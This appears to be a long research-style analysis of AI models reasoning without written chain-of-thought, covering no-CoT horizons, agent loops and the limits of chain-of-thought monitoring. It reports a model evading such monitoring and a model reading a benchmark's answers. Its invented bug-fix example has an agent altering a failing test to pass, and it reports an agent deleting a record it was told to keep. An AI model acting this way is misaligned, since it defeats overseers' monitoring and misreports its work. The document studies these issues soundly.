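The maths results raised concern again. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm over the design. He said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

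His most specific claim, as Sheffield and colleagues quote him, was that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

If that is right, Astra isn't unusually deep. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. At the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues estimate for ordinary transformers, depth would double in that time, so a developer could have built an equally deep model without looping.

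The claim doesn't show whether looping helped, however, because it compares each model with GPT-4 and not with the others. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice as much, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and it's unclear from Pachocki's sentence whether the figure covers a single token or a whole response, which can differ greatly in some looped designs.

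Looping could also help without adding depth. Imagine two models that each pass a token through 60 layers. One has 60 different layers, and the other has 40 but runs the middle 20 twice. Suppose both look up facts mainly in those middle layers. When a question needs two facts, the first model may find the linking fact too late to use it for the second lookup. The second model can use it when the same layers run again. A model without looping can avoid this problem by learning to store facts in several places, but it has to learn them separately for each place.

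Critics of the design therefore have a plausible mechanism that Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out. Nobody outside OpenAI can test it properly without a version of Astra that doesn't loop.

Some evidence suggests that looping doesn't account for most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 already did far better than GPT-5.2 on the nested sums that Baherwani and colleagues used, and it came out before Astra, the model in the report about looping. So OpenAI's models probably made at least one large gain in direct answering without looping. That gain didn't carry over to hard maths, where even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes.

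### Or reinforcement learning?

The statements about causes in OpenAI's card concern CoT controllability, not the ability to answer without reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Astra is much better at this than earlier models. OpenAI reports that the ability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with previous models. The company is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra differs.

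Only a correlation links this evidence about controllability to direct answers. OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capabilities rose together, which would make sense if a model that no longer needs its written reasoning can write whatever it is told to there. If both have the same cause, the evidence about controllability points towards reinforcement learning and away from looping. But two abilities can rise together for different reasons when everything about a model is improving.

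Reinforcement learning could improve direct answers. For example, if OpenAI's training penalised long reasoning, Astra may have learned to do more of the steps internally. OpenAI describes Astra as having less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words. The shorter chains of thought fit that description, but they would also fit a model that had better internal abilities before reinforcement learning began and so had less to write from the start.

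OpenAI could largely separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning by measuring direct answers before, during and after reinforcement learning. A 25-minute horizon beforehand would mean that the ability came from pre-training, while a 4-minute horizon would mean that reinforcement learning produced it. A base model (the network after pre-training only) may need solved examples in the prompt to answer in the right format, but this is manageable.

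### What better prediction shows

Pretraining loss provides some evidence about base models. It measures how well a base model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

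OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by Pachocki, reports the loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models on its own internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

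Most of the later fall in loss happened in 2026. METR fitted a line with one bend to results from 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss is relevant to direct answers because a base model has to predict each token of an existing text in one forward pass, without writing notes first. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, but it is an advantage for studying what models can do without a chain of thought. The timing also fits, since loss began falling quickly in early 2026 and the large gain in the no-CoT horizon appeared in September.

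But loss is a poor measure of direct reasoning, because it is an average over all tokens and very few of them take any reasoning to predict. Suppose that only 10 tokens in 10,000 depend on several unwritten steps, and that a new model raises their average probability from 5% to 90%. This large improvement in direct reasoning would lower the loss by only 0.003, about a week's improvement for OpenAI's models at the 2026 pace. A model could lower its loss by three times as much without reasoning any better, just by making every token 1% more likely, perhaps because it had learned more about the style of OpenAI's programmers.

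Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Those gains in capability came with written reasoning, though, so we can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning also improved direct answers.

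thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on the same data, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two base models' direct answers would test whether loss largely determines what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If it does, the answers should be about equally good. A large difference would mean that something else matters more.

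### Is the fall in loss a new trend?

Even if no-CoT ability does follow loss, the recent pace may not last. gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, that METR's analysis left out the most ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research that hadn't yet gone into a successful run. Several larger runs then followed quickly, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

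OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI systems taking over research work, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. A company can catch up on two years of delayed work only once. But Pachocki also thinks AI could bring a large number of new pre-training methods as soon as 2027, in which case the rapid growth would continue for a different reason.

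Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. If the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 30 tokens and the new one into 25, two models that predict the passage equally well could have losses of 0.90 and 1.08 per token. The older models would then look better than they were, and correcting for this would remove some of the flat stretch before 2026. The steep stretch should be unaffected, since the change came well before it.

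### Two points and a line

The text of the Astra card gives no-CoT horizons for two models. Its chart plots horizons against release dates, but shows a confidence interval only for Astra. The card's short description of the test omits the number of problems and the longest time people took on one, so it is hard to judge whether Astra is too capable for the problem set to measure its horizon well, as Opus 4.6 was for METR's.

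Two models are enough to calculate a growth rate but not to check it, because their measurements fit several different futures equally well. If the horizon kept doubling every three months, Astra's 31 minutes would become more than eight hours within a year. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would reach about an hour and 40 minutes. If Astra's jump came from a single change, such as looping or a delayed pre-training run, the horizon might barely move until the next such change.

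Newer models could narrow this down. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This hints at further progress in answering without written reasoning, but a model can also evade a monitor through careful wording, so the finding can't replace a measured horizon.

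Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models are harder to test because developers can't switch their thinking off. A fair comparison with Astra would need the same problems, the same rules for what counts as a direct answer, and a record showing that no hidden reasoning took place. An even better comparison would use problems written after all the models finished training, and would rerun GPT-5.6 Sol on them.

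## How do agents work when they think little between actions?

An agent is a model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line or a search engine. It can take a small step, look at the result and choose the next step, whereas a model giving a direct answer has to solve the whole problem at once. An agent may therefore finish a long task while writing almost no reasoning.

### The agent loop

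The loop begins with a request, such as "fix this bug". The model may think, and then it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a final response.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models built for agent work, treats the loop as a sequence:

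r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …

Here r is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action and o is the tool's output. Developers call reasoning between tool calls "interleaved thinking". Each stretch can draw on all the earlier reasoning, actions and outputs. If the model skips r₂, it has to choose a₂ based on the request, r₁, a₁ and o₁.

Skipping thinking is normal for Claude when it only has to process a tool's output, even at max effort, so it can make several tool calls in a row without thinking between them. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens.

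### A bug fix in six calls

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing invoice test in a shop's software. The agent thinks only once, before its first tool call. It plans to run the test, read the code behind it, check what else uses that code, fix the code and run all the tests.

| Call | Result | What decided the call | What the log shows of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the invoice test | The test expects 4.36 but gets 4.35 | The plan | The plan |
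| 2. Open the file named in the error | A function cuts off fractions of a cent, so 4.357 becomes 4.35 | The plan and the error message | Both |
| 3. Search for other uses of the function | The tax export uses it too | The plan | The plan and the search term |
| 4. Make the function round, and add the comment "4.357 must give 4.36" | File saved | The plan, and a choice to change the shared function | The comment, but not why the agent changed the function for both uses |
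| 5. Run all the tests | The invoice test passes, but a tax test expects 4.35 and gets 4.36 | The plan | The plan |
| 6. Change the tax test to expect 4.36 | File saved | A choice that the plan didn't cover | Nothing beyond the edit and the failed test |

A reader who has the plan can explain calls 1, 2, 3 and 5. Call 6 matters most but is the hardest to explain from the log. The old tax test may have contained the same mistake as the invoice code, or tax rules may require rounding down, in which case the agent has broken the tax export and removed the warning. The model may have weighed these possibilities inside the network, or it may just have done what makes a failing test pass, and the log would look the same either way. If the final response mentions "an outdated test", the model wrote that explanation after making the choice, and it may not be the real reason.

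A developer may not see the plan, because the newest Claude models return an empty thinking field by default. Several of these models can also write progress updates, short notes on what they have found and what they will do next. A note before call 6 might have revealed the assumption about the tax test. But Anthropic says the model can skip any of these notes, and that developers receive summaries of them only with certain settings. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model writes fewer updates at higher effort and in longer chains of calls.

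### Choices inside a single call

A tool call usually takes many forward passes. In call 6, the model writes the name of the editing tool, then the path of the file, then the new text. Once it has written enough of the path to identify the tax test, it has chosen to change the test rather than the code, and the rest of the call carries out that choice. Probes can sometimes detect such decisions even earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues used them to predict whether a model would call a tool.

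A longer call can make more of the agent's decisions readable. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot on 200 tasks, either with separate tool calls or by writing code. It solved 83.0% of the tasks with separate tool calls and 94.0% with code. On tasks that it solved in every set-up, it needed an average of 19.9 model calls and read 1.07 million tokens with separate tool calls, compared with 7.4 model calls and 222,000 tokens with code.

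The tool-calling agent received camera images after every move, while the code returned images only on request. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers also ran the tool-calling agent with images only on request. It then solved fewer tasks, 68.5%, and read just as many tokens.

Code can specify in advance what the robot should do in several situations, so a reader can inspect those rules before they run. With separate calls, the model chooses again after each result and may give no reason. The number of calls without thinking is therefore a poor measure of how much of an agent's decision-making is hidden.

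### Actions as external memory

Text in a tool call can serve the same purpose as text in a thinking block, because both enter later passes at the first layer. The comment in call 4 records an intermediate result. An agent can also keep a list of remaining steps in a file, put a guess about the cause of a bug into a search query, or print a value halfway through a program. It can also have the computer do a calculation, such as multiplying 147 by 255 with one line of code, and read the result, 37,485.

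An agent with thinking off can therefore still carry out long chains of steps that depend on earlier results, and most of those results may be readable. A log of files, commands and outputs shows what the agent found more clearly than why it looked or which options it rejected.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied when code, files and tool output can replace an agent's earlier reasoning, using 265 points in an agent's work on 31 tasks. When a useful conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later reworked it, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in code, a file or a tool's output. Within the same task, the gap was about 20 percentage points, so differences between tasks explain part of the overall 31-point gap.

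The researchers also changed what the agent could see. It scored 0.872 whether they kept all of its reasoning or only the latest. Deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of it lowered the score to 0.675. In another test, the agent had already saved the relevant code, and clearing its later reasoning made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error.

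### Should an agent keep its old reasoning?

If files and outputs hold the important results, developers could save money by deleting old reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 260 tasks. After each step, they removed about 80% of the reasoning paragraphs, choosing the ones another model could predict most easily, and kept every action and result. The average score rose from 69.9 to 71.8, and token use fell by 18.5%.

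The whole gain came from security tasks, where the score rose from 47.8 to 70.7. The coding score fell from 77.0 to 70.6, and scores on office and web tasks also fell slightly. In a smaller test, deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the average by 5 points, so these scores may vary a lot between runs.

Two other reports found benefits from keeping old reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that it helps across agent benchmarks, most of all in software engineering and in searches that take many steps. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason between tool calls, reports an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks. Models trained to use their earlier reasoning may depend on it more than other models do.

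Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a bug made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keep deleting all but the most recent thinking in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the agent went on working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The commands and edits were still in the conversation, but the agent evidently couldn't recover all its reasons from them.

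The text an agent writes between tool calls may also affect its performance. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final responses under 100 words. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two limits weren't tested separately, so the shorter final responses could also have caused the drop.

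A separate place to think can help an agent even when it can write elsewhere. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested an agent on visual puzzles with and without a scratchpad. Without it, the agent could still write in the structured fields of its tools, but its score fell from 57.5% to 51.75%. Removing the scratchpad also cut the cost by 32%. A model that reasoned in text without the agent's tools and checks scored only 30%, so on these puzzles acting and checking contributed much more than the scratchpad did.

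### Success at each effort level

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Four of the models have the same five settings, and the table shows the percentage of tasks they solved.

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
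| GPT-5.6 Terra, Terminal-Bench | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Terminal-Bench | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, SWE-Bench Pro | 52.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-Bench Pro | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
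| Claude Sonnet 5, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so scores are uncertain by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench and 14 on SWE-Bench Pro. Luna's rise of more than 30 points on Terminal-Bench is too large to be due to chance, but most of the differences on SWE-Bench Pro could be.

Agents marked "None" may still have written out some reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the software required exactly one block of commands per response from these four models, but they could write text around it.

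Sonnet 5's high score with thinking off is probably due to its effort setting. The researchers set an effort level only when thinking was on, and Anthropic's default for Sonnet 5 is high. The "none" column therefore probably shows high effort without thinking, while the "low" column shows low effort with thinking. High effort encourages more tool calls and fuller explanations, which may have made up for the missing thinking.

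The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, agents could find the official solution in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels, so much of the apparent benefit of extra effort had come from looking up the answer.

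### How thinking less can cost more

Higher effort usually costs more, because an agent writes more per call and makes more calls. On tasks from the original version of SWE-Bench Pro that Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Charges for reading the conversation rose from $0.17 to $0.60. The remaining cost, for thinking and other output, rose from about $0.10 to $0.64, so the cost of output per call roughly tripled.

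Turning thinking off doesn't reliably save money, though. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The model rereads the growing conversation at every call. If each call adds the same amount of text, four times as many calls mean roughly 16 times as much reading. Luna's input charges rose about 12-fold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, far more than it saved on reasoning.

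Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* similarly says that, at about the same cost, thinking at low effort works better than no thinking for most tasks. Sonnet 5's results on Terminal-Bench don't contradict this, because they compare different effort levels and don't account for cost.

Hard tasks can still justify high effort. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an Anthropic guide, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max effort on the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. The cost per task was $5.35 at low effort and $19.00 at max. If the score is the share of tasks solved, max effort cost more per solved task (about $61, compared with $47 at low effort) but solved many tasks that low effort did not.

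### Where low effort fails

At low effort, an agent often fails because it stops before it has enough information. It may answer from the first search result when the third was the useful one, or skip a check it would normally make. As Martin points out, the answer can look finished even though it depends on partial information.

Anthropic says that at low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory. This is risky for questions about new software, where its knowledge may be out of date. Anthropic also warns that in long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

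Anthropic suggests raising the effort when a coding agent has missed a file, failed to run the tests or abandoned a large change partway through. If the agent had all the relevant information and clearly tried but still got the answer wrong, Anthropic says a stronger model is more likely to help. These are a developer's recommendations, but they fit how the agent loop works, because more effort can lead the agent to read another file or run another test but doesn't change the model's weights.

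Routine tasks often need less thinking, especially with good instructions. In a customer support test, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort handled 88.9% of the example tickets correctly. After Claude read the failures and added rules about refunds and where to send requests, the score rose to 98.9% at the same cost. On 14 new tickets, the new set-up scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for an older Claude model at high effort with the original prompt. The sample is tiny, and the two set-ups differed in model, prompt and effort level. Still, the added rules show how a prompt can contain decisions that the model would otherwise have to work out for each ticket.

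### When thinking gets in the way

Thinking can stop an agent from taking a useful action, because the agent relies on its own reasoning for something it could have checked. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes tasks that a coordinating model got right only with thinking off. With thinking on, it tried to work out a calculation in its reasoning instead of running code, and confidently gave a wrong answer. In another case, it changed a neutral search query to confirm a guess. It also decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

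Some actions also need precision more than planning. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with thinking before every physical action. The models got better at perception and planning but worse at navigation and at aligning objects. GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling a robot through code suggests that a model could instead plan a sequence of movements and have a program carry it out.

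*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) looked for overthinking and underthinking in an agent that solved maths problems and general research tasks. Overthinking was associated with more tokens, more tool use and longer waits without a matching gain in results, and underthinking with wrong or incomplete answers. The researchers classified the cases using their own rubric, so the link between underthinking and poor answers may partly reflect how they defined underthinking.

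Extra checking also doesn't always help. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both low and xhigh effort, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 6.6 signs of checking at low and 12.3 at xhigh. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average also rose, from 4.3 to 5.5. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort but failed it at max effort, where it checked more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

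More thinking also does little to stop agents from making unnecessary changes. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest level tested, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the researchers conclude that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable.

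## How much AI use is answered without extended reasoning, and why?

Most chatbot messages probably get an answer with little or no extended reasoning, but no public source gives the share. The available figures cover users, tokens or model types, and none can be converted into a share of answers.

### Why the unit matters

Suppose 100 people send a chatbot 1,000 requests in a day. It answers 800 of them directly, using 300 tokens each, and thinks before answering the other 200, using 5,000 tokens each. The prompts, including earlier messages in the conversation, average 6,000 tokens.

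| Unit | Direct answers | Answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80% | 20% |
| Tokens the model writes | 19% | 81% |
| Tokens the model reads or writes | 70% | 30% |

If 100 people send 1,000 requests in a day and 200 of those requests are answered with thinking, the share of people who used thinking could be almost any percentage. It is 100% if each person sent two of the 200 requests, but 10% if ten heavy users sent them all. If one hybrid model handled all 1,000 requests, 100% of the tokens went through a reasoning model, although it thought before only a fifth of its answers.

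Requests from agents are hard to compare with chat messages because an agent sends a new request after every tool result. A task with one long plan followed by 20 calls without thinking counts as 21 requests, 20 of them answered directly, even if most of those calls carry out the plan.

Counting requests or tokens doesn't measure how much was at stake. A chatbot might write 5,000 tokens about a crossword clue, then immediately answer "yes" when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. An agent can delete a customer database with a dozen-token command.

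### Figures that count users

The best-known figures come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who posted them on 10 August 2025, a few days after GPT-5 came out. The share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, took the figures to show how few people had used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o. The most likely reason for the rise is that GPT-5's router had started making that choice for them.

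Altman's figures count someone as a reasoning user even if only one of their 50 messages got reasoning. They leave out business accounts and API users of OpenAI's models. They also date from a launch week, when many people were trying out the new model. Altman expected the use of reasoning to "greatly increase over time", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025).

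Business users look very different. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that 14% of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month had never used reasoning, compared with only 1% of daily users. These figures leave out anyone who has used reasoning even once, so they don't measure how often people use it.

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) concludes that only a small fraction of users regularly use reasoning modes, but gives no number. OpenAI regularly publishes statistics on personal accounts, most recently in *Signals individual data* (2026), which uses a sample of messages up to September 2026. The statistics cover topics, regions, age groups and work use, but not whether the model reasoned before answering.

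### Figures that count tokens or messages

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of billions of these requests and found that the share of tokens going through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by November.

The measure counts all the input and output tokens of reasoning models, and it includes hybrid models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't show that half of the requests involved reasoning. An average request had over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 output tokens, so well over 90% of the tokens were prompt text. Coding requests often had prompts of more than 20,000 tokens, and coding grew from about 11% of all tokens to over 50% in the same year. If programmers moved to reasoning models, the share would have risen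 sharply regardless of how much those models reasoned.

The average output of 400 tokens is more informative because it includes hidden reasoning. If answers with thinking averaged 2,000 tokens and all others averaged 150, about 14% of requests would have involved thinking. With the lengths from the chatbot example, 5,000 and 300, the share would be only about 2%. These lengths are guesses, and answers with very brief thinking would raise the share, but with an average of 400, most requests can't have involved long reasoning.

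OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers and people who like to choose between models. Its data leave out the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps and companies that buy directly from a model's developer. Aubakirova and colleagues call the data representative. That is hard to accept, because people use OpenRouter to get something the main apps don't offer.

Outputs were also short in the server traffic behind *FineServe* (2026), where most had 300 tokens or fewer, whatever the task. If that count includes hidden reasoning, most of these responses contained very little of it. But nearly half of the requests were scientific, so the users were hardly typical. A much larger public record, from *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), covers 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models over a year. It includes the delay before the first token and the amount of stored text that the server reused, but neither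 shows whether the first token began a thinking block or an answer.

An older figure is closer to the right unit because it counts messages. VentureBeat's *AI power rankings upended* reports that reasoning models' share of text messages on Poe, an app that offers many companies' models, rose from about 2% to 10% in the first months of 2025. But a hybrid like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was popular on Poe at the time, doesn't fit neatly into either the reasoning or the non-reasoning group.

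Agents account for a growing share of the tokens that businesses generate. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The heaviest-using tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing B2B Signals* found a gap of 3.5 times and attributed only 36% of it to the number of messages. Token totals therefore mostly reflect long tasks at a minority of firms, and are a poor guide to ordinary chatbot questions.

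### What the defaults suggest

Few people change their settings, so the defaults are indirect evidence of how models answer. In Altman's figures, for example, use of reasoning multiplied within days once people no longer had to ask for it.

OpenAI soon reversed that change for most of its users. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant instead. Altman's 7% figure predates this reversal, so the current share could be lower.

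Instant models have remained the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Free and Go users get unlimited everyday text chats with an Instant model and must select "Think" for more reasoning. The Medium, High and Extra High levels are only available on higher paid plans.

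ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos*. Epoch AI gives 35 million consumer subscribers for July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users for August, so about 4% of users were paying for a personal plan then. Unless that share has changed a great deal, most people's messages go to Instant by default.

"Instant" isn't quite the same as a direct answer, though. An Instant model can still write out steps in its response, and the help page describes the level only as fast. Business customers can turn on a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. With GPT-6, a response may begin while the model is still thinking and add detail later, so a quick first sentence no longer rules out thinking.

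Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, at which it may skip thinking on simple queries. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens. In the test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 mostly answered without thinking when choosing between pairs of options. Those questions were short and artificial, but many everyday questions are also short.

In January 2026, Google added an "Answer now" button to its Gemini app, which cuts the model's thinking short. Reports differ on which model then answers. According to Storyboard18's *Google adds 'Answer Now' button to Gemini for faster AI responses* (2026), the answer still comes from the Thinking or Pro model the user selected. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the app, as writing that it uses "the 3 Flash model". Woodward's statement is the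 better evidence. If it is right, people who press the button get an answer from a different model, so these answers can't be used to judge how well the Pro model does without thinking.

ChatGPT has a similar button. The two companies presumably added these buttons because enough people get tired of waiting, but neither has said how often people press them.

### The figure nobody publishes

No public source measures what share of answers from any major chatbot or API used no thinking tokens. Even less is known about how many of those were direct answers, with no written working in the response either. There are also no public measurements of these shares for agents' actions, or of how either share varies with the importance of the decision.

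The first of these would be easy for companies to report, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers already count the thinking tokens in each request for billing. The second would require a program to check the responses for written steps, much as OpenAI already uses automated systems to sort messages by topic. Importance is the hardest to measure, because it's often impossible to tell from a short question what someone will do with the answer.

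### Why writing costs more than reading

Thinking is slow and expensive because a model needs a separate forward pass for each token it writes, and in each pass the chip has to load the model's weights from memory again. Reading a prompt is faster per token because all the tokens are already there, so the model can process them together.

A chip that can load 3.5 trillion bytes and do a thousand trillion operations each second would take 20 milliseconds to load a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. Reading takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the model would read a 5,000-token prompt in 0.7 seconds. Writing requires loading the weights again for each token, so 5,000 tokens would take 100 seconds to write, while a direct answer of 300 tokens would take 6 seconds.

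Companies reduce the cost by serving many people at once. If 50 users share the chip, each load of the weights can produce one token for each of them, so the cost per token falls steeply. But each user still waits 100 seconds for 5,000 tokens. Every unfinished response also takes up memory, which limits how many people a chip can serve at once.

Prices reflect this, and developers usually charge several times as much per output token as per input token. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token prompt with a 300-token direct answer costs half a cent. If the model writes 5,000 tokens instead, the request costs 5.2 cents. Anthropic bills for all of a model's thinking as output, even when the customer sees none of it, and charges for it again as input if it stays in the conversation.

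Some products need immediate answers. Intercom, a customer service company, built a phone agent on OpenAI's models. Even brief pauses can make callers hang up, so the company cut the delay by 48% in 2025. OpenAI is also still making its Instant models faster. OKdiario reports that on questions that need a web search, GPT-6 Instant starts answering 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant did.

Pricing also matters, because extra thinking brings in revenue when a developer pays by the token but only adds to the company's costs when someone uses a free plan or pays a fixed monthly fee. That fits OpenAI's decision to end automatic reasoning for Free and Go users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* offers another explanation, that most users don't want to wait for models that can take minutes to answer. Both may be true, but impatience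 alone doesn't explain why automatic thinking is still an option for business customers, who presumably dislike waiting as well.

### Why people still pay for thinking

For many everyday questions, people lose little when a model answers without extended reasoning. In Epoch AI's survey of American adults, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look something up, compared with 18% for technical tasks. Extended reasoning helps far less with recall questions than with competition maths, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores showed.

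People with harder work choose differently. OpenAI reports that the average organisation using its API used about 320 times as many reasoning tokens in late 2025 as a year before. That growth started from a tiny base, since the full version of o1 came out only in December 2024, and it doesn't show what share of requests used reasoning. In OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers, those who reported saving more time also made more use of advanced features such as GPT-5 Thinking. This is weak evidence that extended reasoning saved the time, since enthusiastic users may do more of everything and report larger savings, but it does help explain why companies can charge for extended reasoning.

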